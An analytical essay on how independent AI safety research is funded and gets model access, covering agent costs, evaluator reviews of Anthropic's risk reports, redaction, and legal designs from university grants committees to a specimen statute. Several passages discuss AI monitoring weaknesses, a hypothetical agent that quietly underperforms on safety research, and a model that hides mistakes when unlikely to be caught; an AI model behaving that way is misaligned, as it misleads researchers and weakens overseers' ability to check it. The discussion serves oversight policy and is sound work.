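In two papers published in 1974, Pfeffer and Salancik compared departments at the University of Illinois. Those that brought in the most outside grants and contracts tended to have the most power, and powerful departments got a larger share of the university's general budget than their teaching load explained. This is only a correlation, and a good department may win both grants and respect on merit. But it suggests that a university can keep outsiders off its committees and still give the most influence to the people who bring in outside money.

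### What frontier research costs

In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used AI agents worth $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, writing and running code as it goes. Giving 200 safety researchers at a public institute the same help on 250 working days a year would cost 200 × $2,400 × 250, or $120 million a year. An endowment that pays out 4 per cent a year, roughly what a cautious fund can spend without shrinking, would have to hold $3 billion to cover this. The $120 million would not cover salaries or training runs, in which researchers train several versions of a model to find out what causes a fault.

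Several of the assumptions could be badly wrong. The calculation treats the median as an average, but some researchers use far more, up to $23,000 a day according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). It uses list prices, though a large customer might get a discount. It also assumes that use stays level, but use has been growing. Fortune reported a median of just over $600 a day in mid-August, so the October figure was nearly four times as high, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

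| Change to the example | Cost per year | Endowment at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $120 million | $3 billion |
| Use at August's level of $600 a day | $30 million | $750 million |
| Half-price discount | $60 million | $1.5 billion |
| 30 researchers instead of 200 | $18 million | $450 million |
| Ten of the 200 use $23,000 a day | $172 million | $4.3 billion |
| Use doubles twice more | $480 million | $12 billion |

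The payout rate matters less. At 5 per cent the original endowment would be $2.4 billion, and at 3 per cent it would be $4 billion. Growth in use matters most and is the hardest to predict. If use doubled every month for a year, the bill would reach about $490 billion, so the trend has to end, but nobody planning an endowment today could say at what level. Mexico's endowment for its national university was too small from the start, but an AI institute's endowment could be generous at first and still become too small within a year.

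Existing safety funding is small by comparison. Even the version with 30 researchers would cost more than Wallsten's whole proposed institute, which would cost about $12 million a year. Redwood's $36 million grant would pay for agents for 200 researchers for 75 working days.

The institute would not have to match OpenAI. The agents completed fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop". Heavy use of agents is also a poor measure of useful work. But the researchers do value them. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, though the question was hypothetical.

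A rich government could afford $120 million a year. Choosing a supplier is harder, because the companies that sell the best agents are the ones the institute is supposed to examine. Renting chips to run other models only partly avoids this, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google are among the largest firms that rent them out. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google also develops its own models. A national computing centre would give the institute another supplier, but the officials who allocated the centre's time would gain some of the same power over the institute.

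An evaluator depends more on a developer that donates model use than on one that sells it. At OpenAI's median rate, agents for one researcher cost $600,000 a year, which is more than most nonprofits pay anyone. A developer that donated this much could end the gift without breaking a contract, and the evaluator would have to find the money or work more slowly. Mink, a journalist who covered OpenAI's September figures, says that developers' staff get powerful models early and can learn to use them before anyone else, an advantage that outside researchers cannot buy.

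### Levels of access

Funding does not guarantee researchers enough access to a model. A researcher who pays full price for an ordinary account gets only the model's answers, and many safety questions cannot be answered from those alone.

| Access | What the researcher can examine | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Answers, after the company's filters | Counting how often the model gives dangerous help |
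| Research account | Answers with fewer filters, the probabilities behind each word, a version that does not change | Separating the model's behaviour from the filters', and repeating an experiment |
| Weights, or a tool that exposes internal activity | What happens inside the model as it answers | Tracing a behaviour and altering it |
| Training records and earlier versions | How the model became what it is | Finding when a fault appeared and what caused it |
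| Access like an employee's | Unreleased models, monitoring logs, internal documents and staff | Checking whether the company does what it says |

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains why testing a model through an ordinary user account can mislead. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a filter may have caught the question, the model may have declined, or the interface may have blocked the answer. A tester who cannot tell which happened might attribute the refusal to the model when the filter was responsible. That protection would be lost if someone stole the weights and ran the model without the filter. The company may also change the model during a study, so that later results describe a different system from earlier ones.

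Published weights give outsiders much of this access, but only for models whose makers release them. In July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally, so no outside account could reach it.

### Accounts that the company can close

The developer writes the terms for all these kinds of access. When Longpre and colleagues reviewed leading companies' terms of service in March 2024, the terms prohibited independent tests for most of the sensitive faults. Companies have a good reason for such rules, since a request for malware looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal. But they can enforce the rules against researchers as well as criminals. Reid Southen, who co-wrote the review, lost his account with the image generator Midjourney after showing that it reproduced stills from films.

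The consequences went beyond the people who lost accounts. The paper describes researchers who chose milder subjects, such as harmful text instead of more provocative images, because they did not know what a company would tolerate. Some shared their findings only with close contacts. Others had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its research programmes, which did not have to explain rejections. These observations come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so they are weak evidence of how often companies retaliated. They are good evidence that researchers feared retaliation, though, and fear alone can lead researchers to avoid a subject.

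The paper's remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. The company would make a legal promise not to sue over research done in good faith, provided that the researcher followed a published policy for reporting faults. It would also make a technical promise not to suspend researchers' accounts. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, the company could let universities or nonprofits vouch for account holders, or give reasons for each suspension and hear appeals.

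A researcher could then register through a university, try to get dangerous answers out of a model, report any it gave, and publish after the agreed wait without risking the next project. Companies would lose little, because outside testers often find faults that their own staff have missed. The promise would be well worth having, but it would protect only the access a researcher already has, and would not open the weights or the training records to anyone. It is also voluntary, so a company could withdraw it about as easily as an Argentine president could once cancel a decree.

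Companies do cut off customers. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had ended OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI had broken terms that forbid using Claude to build a competing product. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception was sensible, but Anthropic decided what fell within it. A university laboratory that trains its own small models to test a safety method might worry about whether its work would count as safety evaluation or as building a competing product.

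### What METR saw and what it could publish

Evaluators with a developer's permission can see much more, and METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show what happens to the material afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) is unlikely. It claims, among other things, that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

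*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was METR's first review of this document. The reviewers read only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models could not yet do enough damage, and much less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

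Anthropic left some examples out of the public version, and those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful outsider who saw only the public version would probably have thought better of the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology without changing any of its conclusions.

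In November METR published a second review and a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, both based on far more access. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In the study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that the company's recent progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8.

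This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is believable, since a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research would be very useful to its rivals and could make the race between them more dangerous. But readers can't tell whether a particular redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. Readers do know roughly how much the missing evidence matters, because METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

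Redactions hardly affected the conclusions of METR's pilot study of four companies last spring. In October the reviewers saw one document and lost nothing to redaction. They saw much more in November but could publish little of the best material. These reviews are too few to establish a rule, but greater access is likely to lead to more redaction because evaluators will see more that is worth hiding from competitors.

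Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Otherwise, she argued, outsiders cannot tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, and companies have a reason to hire the friendly one. Cotra had worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as the people who wrote it. The November assessment did not meet Cotra's standard, though this was not METR's fault.

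METR's verdicts may also have some effect on the companies. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It agreed that the risk of automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR expected the public version to change after its review. Such a correction is a modest success, but an evaluator without access could not have asked for it.

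In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The comparison with banks is weak on the last point, because the law gives bank supervisors powers that the bank cannot take away.

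Gyges goes too far in treating the arrangement as worthless. Anthropic also needs METR, because investors and legislators may trust a company's claims more when a respected evaluator has checked them, and ending METR's access after a harsh review would look terrible. Pfeffer and Salancik would call this mutual dependence, and it probably helps explain why METR could publish such blunt conclusions. The dependence is unequal, however, because Anthropic could hire another evaluator, while METR has nowhere else to study Anthropic's models.

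### Research tools that come from the developers

Safety researchers also depend on developers' models as tools. They use agents to write code, run experiments and read the results. Anthropic's risk report even includes a review, written by Claude, of the report's assessment of Claude's own risks. If a model works worse on safety research than on other work, every laboratory that uses it will have the same problem.

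Suppose an agent completed 16 per cent of a set of coding tasks when researchers described them as work to make models more capable, but only 10 per cent when they described the same tasks as safety research. Its training might have caused this gap by accident, because some safety research looks sinister out of context. For example, researchers may teach a model to evade monitors so that they can build better ones.

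An agent that quietly does a bad job would harm the research much more than one that openly refuses, because it may convince the researcher that a good idea has failed. After a refusal, the researcher can explain the purpose or write the code by hand.

At these rates, a laboratory would need 1.6 times as many attempts to finish the same amount of safety work. If the gap applied to everything the 200 researchers did, their bill would rise from $120 million to $192 million. The gap almost certainly would not apply so evenly, and repeated attempts might not help with a task the model keeps avoiding.

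If the developer had not intended the gap, nobody would have directed any research. But an outside laboratory could not examine the agent's training to find the cause of the gap, nor could it correct the gap. It could give the same task to agents from several developers, vary the stated purpose, and have people check a sample of the failures. For the most sensitive work, it might prefer to run a weaker model with published weights on its own chips, because nobody else could change that model.

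### A developer that governs itself

A radical alternative is to make the developer self-governing instead of the laboratory. A legislature could turn a developer into a public corporation modelled on Argentina's national universities. Shareholders would lose their votes, and ministers could not give it orders. A council of fifteen would run it, with five members elected by its staff, five elected by safety researchers outside the industry, and five drawn by lot from the public. The corporation would own its models and chips, so its researchers would not need anyone's permission to study them. But it would receive no public money and would have to fund itself by selling its models.

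Suppose the institution sells $10 billion of model access a year and spends $7 billion on compute and $3 billion on everything else. It has to order chips in advance, so its council signs contracts for the next three years. The payments are due whatever its researchers find during that time.

Two safety teams then each ask for chips worth $100 million, and the council can afford only one request. One team wants to stop the model leaking customers' files when an attacker tricks it, which the sales staff expect to win $300 million in contracts from banks. The other wants to find out whether the model hides its mistakes when it is unlikely to be caught, which no customer has asked about. The council funds the work on leaks and plans to use the proceeds to pay for the study of hidden mistakes. Every member could defend this decision in public, because protecting files is safety research and the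 decision makes more safety research affordable later.

The work on leaks succeeds, and the team hires forty people. All forty can vote in the next staff election, and their leader can fairly say that the team paid for its colleagues' chips. The team then gains influence, following the pattern that Pfeffer and Salancik found in Illinois. The council now includes more people who think research should pay for itself, though it has not become corrupt.

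In the third year, the other team gets half of what it asked for. It finds that the model hides mistakes in 2 per cent of long tasks and recommends holding back the next model for three months. If the delay lost a fifth of a quarter's $2.5 billion in sales, it would cost the corporation $500 million. The chip contracts are fixed, so the money would have to come out of the other $3 billion, which pays everyone's salaries. The corporation has no owner who could cover the loss. The council asks the team to repeat the study before it decides, which is reasonable, but it did not ask the same of the team whose results were about to bring in money. The next model goes on sale while the second study is under way.

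Younger researchers will have noticed which projects lead to promotions and which lead to requests for more evidence, so the next round of proposals contains several about protecting customers' files and none about hidden mistakes. The council has directed the research through its own control over chips, and because of its income, it had a financial reason to do so. A law against outside orders would not prevent this, because no minister, donor, shareholder or anyone else outside ordered or intended it.

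Such a corporation would still do a lot of good safety work, perhaps more than any university. It would try hard to prevent leaks, fraud and embarrassing answers, because these drive customers away. But research would suffer if its most important possible finding were a reason to sell less.

Idealism might make the problem worse. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic tries to raise standards across the industry by example, and that this works far better for a company at the frontier. The argument may well be right, but it gives a council of sincere safety researchers the same reason to put sales first as a council of salesmen, since staying at the frontier takes chips and buying chips takes revenue. Each time safety research competes with the next big model, the council can tell itself that the model also serves safety.

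Earning its own income does not always affect an institution this way. The Federal Reserve funds itself mainly with interest on the bonds it holds, and nobody can take those bonds away because they dislike a decision on interest rates. The self-governing developer, however, earns its income from customers, who can leave if they dislike its decisions.

### Competitors, reputation and a protected share

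Amodei would object that real companies behave better than this. He lists costly steps that Anthropic took for safety within a year, including backing a Californian AI law, putting strong biological safeguards on its models and delaying its Mythos model. The company also contributed 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. At June's valuation of $965 billion, that stake would be worth about $48 billion, enough to endow the 200 researchers' agents sixteen times over, though the fund may spend it on other things.

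This is the best evidence against the thought experiment. A company that depends on sales can evidently accept large losses for safety when its leaders want to. Mowshowitz agrees that the steps were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Amodei was replying to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed moves in the other direction. One was a new version of the company's safety policy, which dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends that change as necessary for flexibility. So the pressure does not determine every decision, but it recurs with every budget, and a council would have to resist it each time.

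Competition solves only part of the problem, because customers will leave a developer over unsafe models only if the danger is to themselves and they can see it. A bank notices when a model leaks its files, but it is unlikely to notice that the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, which would mostly harm people who are not the developer's customers. Competition also shrinks the surplus that pays for research without a market. Rivals do have a useful motive to find each other's faults. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, but they did this by agreement, and either could have refused.

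Reputation works better against dangers that customers cannot see, because a disaster could ruin the company that caused it, and a council with foresight would spend money to avoid one. But reputation depends on what other people learn, and the council controls most of the evidence. If a finding would damage the corporation's reputation, the council has a reason to fix the fault but also a reason to delay the paper. The lost sales would appear in this year's accounts, while the disaster may never happen or may happen under a later council.

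The most promising objection is that a law could reserve a fixed share of income for safety research and let a separate board spend it. At 10 per cent, the corporation would have to set aside $1 billion a year, and the study of hidden mistakes would no longer compete with the next model for funding, which would remove much of the distortion. Such a law would be far stronger than OpenAI's undefined pledge of 20 per cent of its compute, because a court could enforce a percentage of audited sales.

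The safety board would still have a stake in those sales. If one of its findings cut them by a fifth, its budget would fall by $200 million. The law could reduce this effect by basing the budget on average sales over the past five years. A one-year drop to $8 billion would then lower the base only to $9.6 billion and cost the board $40 million at first. The remaining incentive might be weak enough for conscientious people to ignore.

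The council would also have a strong incentive to label its ordinary work as safety research. Protecting customers' files qualifies under any sensible definition, and so does much of the work that makes a model reliable enough to sell. If the council moved those projects onto the protected budget, it could meet the 10 per cent requirement without funding any research it didn't want. The law would have to let the safety board decide what counts as safety research, and the board would need enough independence to reject the council's claims.

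The board can also spend its reserved money only on what others are willing to sell. In a year when chips are scarce, the council could send the full $1 billion on time and keep the chips for training. It could also withhold an unreleased model for security reasons, some of them valid. The board's researchers would be the best funded in the field but would still need the council's permission to study its newest model.

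## Legal designs that could close the gap

A safety institute needs money, chips and access to models, and it may have to get all three from people who would not welcome its findings. Universities and public health researchers have faced similar problems, and some have found ways to let one party pay for research while another decides what it covers. A few newer schemes also cover chips and models. Each solves part of the problem, so it makes sense to look at them separately before trying to combine them in one law.

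### Britain's grants committee

From 1919 to 1989, British ministers set the total public funding for universities, and the University Grants Committee divided it among them. The Chancellor of the Exchequer set up the committee, according to The National Archives' *Records of the University Grants Committee*. A letter in Times Higher Education calls it a buffer between the Treasury and the academy.

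The committee visited the universities, asked what they needed and advised the Treasury on a total. For most of the period, ministers fixed that total for five years at a time. The committee then gave each university a block grant, a single sum to spend on teaching and research as the university chose. A minister who disliked a sociologist at Leeds could not stop that one salary. He could cut the total for every university, but Leeds might then keep the sociologist and close something else.

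According to a speech in the University of New Brunswick's *1950 Fredericton Encaenia* (1950), the committee had no members in active university service for its first 24 years. This kept members from voting money to their own employers. The serving academics who joined later knew more about current work, but they also had friends among the applicants.

The system worked best while total funding was growing. Inflation in the 1970s broke the five-year settlements, and in 1981 the government made deep cuts. The committee, rather than ministers, divided the cuts, and it chose to do so unevenly. Salford lost more than 40 per cent of its grant over three years, while a few universities lost less than a tenth. In 1986 the committee held its first "Research Selectivity Exercise", which WordDisk's *University Grants Committee (UK)* describes as deciding how research money was divided. This gave departments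 a reason to do work that the assessors would rate highly, so a committee that keeps ministers from directing research can end up directing it itself.

The committee's authority came from a Treasury decision and long habit, not a statute. In 1964 the government moved it to the education department, and on 1 April 1989 the Universities Funding Council took over its work. The education secretary, Kenneth Baker, announced the date on which the committee's office would close (Hansard, 1989). The new council's statute let the minister attach conditions to its funding and give it directions, and the council lasted four years. An article on Wonkhe argues that the old bargain, in which governments funded universities and left them to run themselves, survived until the end of a later funding council, HEFCE. Even so, the informal committee lasted far longer than its first statutory replacement, which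 suggests that a statute is not always the safer choice.

A similar committee could protect an AI safety institute from a minister who disliked one of its reports. But the committee could only divide money, and even an institute with a generous block grant would need a developer's permission to study that developer's models. Finding members would also be harder than it was in 1919. A retired chemist could still judge a chemistry department, but someone who left AI research three years ago may not understand how current models work. Most of the people who do work for a developer or know the applicants personally.

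### Money from both sides

The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies how air pollution affects people. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry set it up in 1980, when neither trusted the other's science, and both have funded it ever since.

Sponsors help decide which subjects the institute researches but have no say in individual studies. The agency's description of the process appears on HigherGov, which republishes federal award records. The institute consults its sponsors on a five-year plan. A research committee then invites competing proposals, chooses among them and oversees the work. The board approves the choice after checking how the committee made it. When a study is finished, a separate review committee publishes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses alongside the report.

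The hardest test of this design came from a study the institute had not funded. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that adults in the most polluted of six American cities died at a rate 26 per cent higher than those in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, but it agreed to give the data to the institute.

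The institute chose a team that had played no part in the original work, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first checked samples of the computer files against the original questionnaires and death certificates. It then repeated the calculations and tried other statistical models, other pollutants and other explanations, such as differences in education. Its report in 2000 reproduced the Harvard estimate almost exactly. The link between particles and deaths held up in most of the further tests, though it was stronger among people with less schooling, and sulphur dioxide also seemed to matter in the larger study.

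This was bad news for carmakers, who had helped pay for it, but about twenty vehicle and engine makers still sponsor the institute. Its recent work includes findings that different groups may dislike. One study in the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) found that local measures against traffic congestion had done little to prevent harm to newborns, but national exhaust rules had probably helped.

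Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes the funding as typically balanced between the agency and the industry. The latest accounts show how that balance can shift:

| Income, millions of dollars | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | 4.30 | 2.22 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.38 | 5.14 |
| Industry | 5.27 | 5.25 |
| Other | 1.01 | 0.64 |
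| Total | 12.97 | 13.25 |

The agency paid slightly more than half of the total in both years. But its grants for the institute's original subject fell by 48 per cent, while its contracts for work on oil and gas more than doubled. Some of this may be due to the timing of the agency's payments, and a new grant of $15 million over five years should restore part of the loss. It is still a good example of a funder shifting an institute's work without rejecting any studies.

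The award record also lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the agency goals that the new grant serves. This is probably a routine label, but joint funding works only while government and industry want different answers, and a government can adopt the industry's view. With AI this could happen quickly, since governments that buy models and want their own companies to win share some of developers' reasons to prefer favorable findings.

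Insurers might be better adversaries, because an insurer that has to pay when a model leaks a bank's files wants to know how likely a leak is before it sets a premium. However, it would have no reason to fund research on harm that nobody has insured.

The Six Cities case is encouraging for research that depends on confidential material, because people on both sides accepted a result they could not check for themselves. But the reanalysis took about three years, far too long for an AI model that its developer may replace within months. The Harvard team also wanted the dispute settled, whereas a developer that expects an embarrassing result can refuse to share its records.

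### A public computer in California

California's plan for public computing power relies on a university that the state constitution protects. SB 53, the state's law on large AI developers, provides for a computing cluster called CalCompute. The cluster would support AI research and safety testing, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

CalCompute does not exist yet. The section of the law that CounselStack reproduces creates a consortium of 14 unpaid members to design it. The consortium must report by 1 January 2027 on what CalCompute would cost, who would run it and how it would choose its users, and then disband. The design must include a platform that CalCompute fully owns and hosts, and the consortium must try to place CalCompute within the University of California.

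The University of California is an attractive model because of its legal status. The *California Constitution* (Justia) gives its governing board, the Regents, "full powers of organization and government". The legislature may step in only for limited purposes, such as keeping the university's funds secure or requiring competitive bids for contracts. It can't remove this protection with an ordinary law, because California voters have to approve any change to the constitution.

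The university does not govern itself in the Argentine sense, though. The governor appoints 18 regents to 12-year terms, with the state senate's approval. Seven more people, including the governor, are regents because of the office they hold. Two of the 12-year terms begin each year except the first year of a governor's term, so a governor normally fills six seats in four years and twelve in eight. After eight years, the governor and those twelve appointees would hold 13 of the 25 seats. The regents may add a professor and a student to the board, but faculty and students don't elect any members. A governor who serves two terms could therefore gain considerable influence over the board without breaking any rule.

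The federal government tested the university's independence in 2025. That summer it froze $584 million in research funding to the Los Angeles campus, which it accused of allowing antisemitism and other discrimination, and demanded about $1.2 billion and policy changes. In November a federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked the demand. Fortune (2025) reports that she also barred the government from cancelling the university's funds over alleged discrimination without first notifying the affected faculty and holding a hearing. The government dropped its appeal in February 2026, after Lin agreed to change some of the order's wording (Murphy and Simoes, 2026, *Trump administration drops appeal of order blocking $1.2 billion UCLA settlement*).

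The university's employees brought this case, and the university was not a party. The judge relied on federal law because a state constitution cannot control a federal grant. An institution with billions of dollars at stake may prefer to negotiate quietly, so it helps if researchers have their own right to sue.

CalCompute has stalled for a simpler reason. Under the last line of its section, nothing takes effect until the legislature funds it. In April 2026, the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) included $360,000 and one permanent post for the state's technology department to carry out its own duties under SB 53, but had no item for CalCompute. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says on an undated page that nobody has appointed the consortium because there is still no appropriation.

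A nonprofit also called CalCompute has offered to write the report. It is seeking about $13,700 in donations, including $3,700 for AI language models to help with the research and writing. The effort is admirable, but the law assigns the report to the official consortium, and the legislature would have no duty to act on the nonprofit's version.

If the state eventually builds the cluster, an institute could use it to run models with published weights and train small ones of its own, without renting chips from a company that has invested in a developer. Whoever allocates time on the cluster could still direct research, and the law lets the consortium decide how to allocate it. An official who answers to the governor would appoint eight of the consortium's 14 members. The law also lets the university take private donations for the project and does not bar developers from donating.

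The university is also a large customer of the developers. inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that the university announced another agreement in November 2026 to give students ChatGPT, while also considering its own AI systems. The state's community colleges have asked for $21 million next year to develop a more independent network. The network might serve students well, but $21 million is less than a fifth of the $120 million a year that 200 safety researchers could spend on AI agents alone.

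### What a public model can show

Two Swiss public universities trained their own model, so they did not need a developer's permission. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which came mainly from researchers at the federal institutes of technology in Lausanne and Zurich and at the national supercomputing centre, which the Zurich institute runs. Swiss law gives both institutes autonomy in teaching and research, although the federal government appoints their presidents and sets broad goals.

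Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (also called weights). The team trained each on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in more than a thousand languages, using up to 4,096 specialised chips at once. It published the weights, the training code, the tools for rebuilding the data and copies of the model from different stages of training.

Those intermediate copies are especially useful for safety research. If the finished model tends to agree with a user's mistakes, a researcher can test each earlier copy to find when the habit appeared, then look at the text the model was training on at that point. To check the explanation, the researcher can remove the suspected text and train again. The smaller model needs about a ninth of the computing that the larger one does, so a laboratory could train eight altered versions of it with the computing needed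 for one large run.

The drawback is that Apertus was trained with much less computation than a frontier model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the larger Apertus model took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about sixteen times as many. The first Apertus models also lacked the long trial-and-error training on computer tasks that developers now use to produce agents. If that training is what teaches a model to hide its mistakes, researchers will not find that behavior by studying these models.

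A public model is therefore useful for developing methods but poorly suited to settling questions about another developer's product. If a test for deception fails on Apertus, it probably needs more work before anyone trusts it on a frontier model. If it succeeds, researchers still need access to the frontier model to try it there. Switzerland could pay for a much larger model, but the closer that model came to the frontier, the more the country's universities would have to worry about chips, customers and rivals, as any developer does.

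### Duties on developers

The European Union has gone furthest towards compulsory access. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks across the Union, or when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer obeys the law. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from August 2026.

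This would solve the access problem for a study that the Commission wants. An independent researcher with a different question has no right to start a study, so a public authority would choose the problem instead of the developer. The Commission also has to negotiate with governments that want AI companies to invest in Europe.

The Digital Services Act, an older European law on online platforms, comes closer to what researchers need. It lets them apply to a national regulator for a very large platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator then decides. The researchers choose the question, but it must concern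 risks that the law covers.

SB 53 gives outsiders no such right. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) summarises the largest developers' duties, which include publishing their safety frameworks and assessing catastrophic risks. According to the analysis for the California Legislature, any frontier developer must also report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. These rules produce useful information, but the developers collect all of it.

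Levies have made less progress, and neither the EU nor the United States appears to make developers pay for safety research by outsiders. The EU's Digital Services Act charges the largest platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. A company that made no profit owes nothing, which would be a serious flaw in a levy on AI developers, since they can have large sales and still lose money. In 2025 a European court annulled the fee decisions against Meta and TikTok because the Commission had put its method of calculation in the wrong kind of legal act, so a levy should have its formula in the statute itself.

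Whistleblower law protects people after they have seen something wrong. California's SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. European rules also cover contractors and job applicants, and they protect people who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. In 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect employees and contractors nationwide.

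These laws are worth having, but they do little about who controls the direction of research. A manager who refuses to provide chips for a study of deception has broken no law, so the researcher has no violation to report.

### A specimen statute

A legislature could combine these parts in one law. The draft below is for a public institute of about 200 researchers in a country where at least some of the large developers do business.

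> 1. Appointments. A council of nine appoints the director, who may be dismissed only for serious misconduct. Three groups each elect three councillors for three-year terms: the institute's researchers, safety researchers elsewhere who take no money from developers, and members of the public drawn by lot. One councillor from each group leaves every year. Councillors may not hold shares in a developer, or work for one until two years after they leave the council. Only a judge may suspend the council, and only for a serious breach of this law, for no more than sixty days.

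The field is so small that one group could gain control of this council, perhaps the people most frightened of AI. The public's three councillors could not outvote the other six. The best safeguard is a second committee modelled on the Health Effects Institute's, with statisticians and other scientists from outside the field who publish their criticisms alongside each report. This would make the effects of capture easier to see, though it would not prevent it.

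> 2. Income. Each large developer pays 0.3 per cent of its previous year's model sales into the institute's own account, in quarterly instalments that begin when this law takes effect. If sales fall, the developers together must still pay at least 95 per cent of what they paid the year before. The institute may not accept gifts from developers. It must build up savings equal to two years' costs. The institute, or any of its researchers, may sue anyone who withholds the money.

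If the developers together sold $100 billion of model access a year, the levy would raise $300 million. After the $120 million for agents, this would leave $180 million for salaries, chips and everything else. If the institute published a finding that cut sales by a fifth, its income would fall by at most $15 million. Basing the levy on a five-year average of sales would also reduce the loss, but it would raise too little in a fast-growing industry. If sales had doubled every year to reach $100 billion, their average would be less than $39 billion and the levy would raise only $116 million, less than the cost of the agents.

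Developers would object to the cost and probably pass it on to their customers, who would pay an extra 30 cents on a bill of $100. Legislators could object with better reason that a fixed levy stops them from moving the money to something more urgent. That is a real loss, but if they could easily move the money, they could also use that power to punish the institute. They could still change the rate by passing a new law, and their auditors could check how the institute spends the money.

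> 3. Compute. The institute owns enough chips to run the largest models with published weights and to train small models. A developer that sells access to its models must sell the institute access at the lowest price any customer pays, and may not end that access without a court's permission.

Chips go out of date quickly, and public projects are slow. More than a year after California passed SB 53, CalCompute apparently still had nobody to design it. The institute therefore has good reason to own only the chips it needs for its most sensitive work and rent the rest. The duty to sell matters more than the chips, because it would leave the developer with about as little influence as an electricity company. But that duty does not guarantee that the developer's agents will work equally well on every subject, so the institute would need its own chips to check.

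> 4. Access. The institute may examine any model that meets the criteria in this law, as well as its weights, training records and monitoring logs. This includes models that the developer uses only internally. The developer has 15 days to object, on the ground that it does not have the material or that the examination would create a serious security risk. A judge with technical advisers rules on the objection. The weights stay on the developer's machines.

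Security is the most serious objection to the law. Anyone who can inspect the weights of every leading model is an obvious target for spies, and a public institute may be easier to infiltrate than a company that pays its guards better. The institute could reduce the danger by sending a separate team to each developer, under the same checks as the developer's own staff, so that no researcher has access to two companies' models. Some risk would remain, but developers already accept similar risks when they let in contractors and outside evaluators. If a model seems too dangerous for even a few vetted inspectors to see, that danger is a reason for someone outside the company to examine it.

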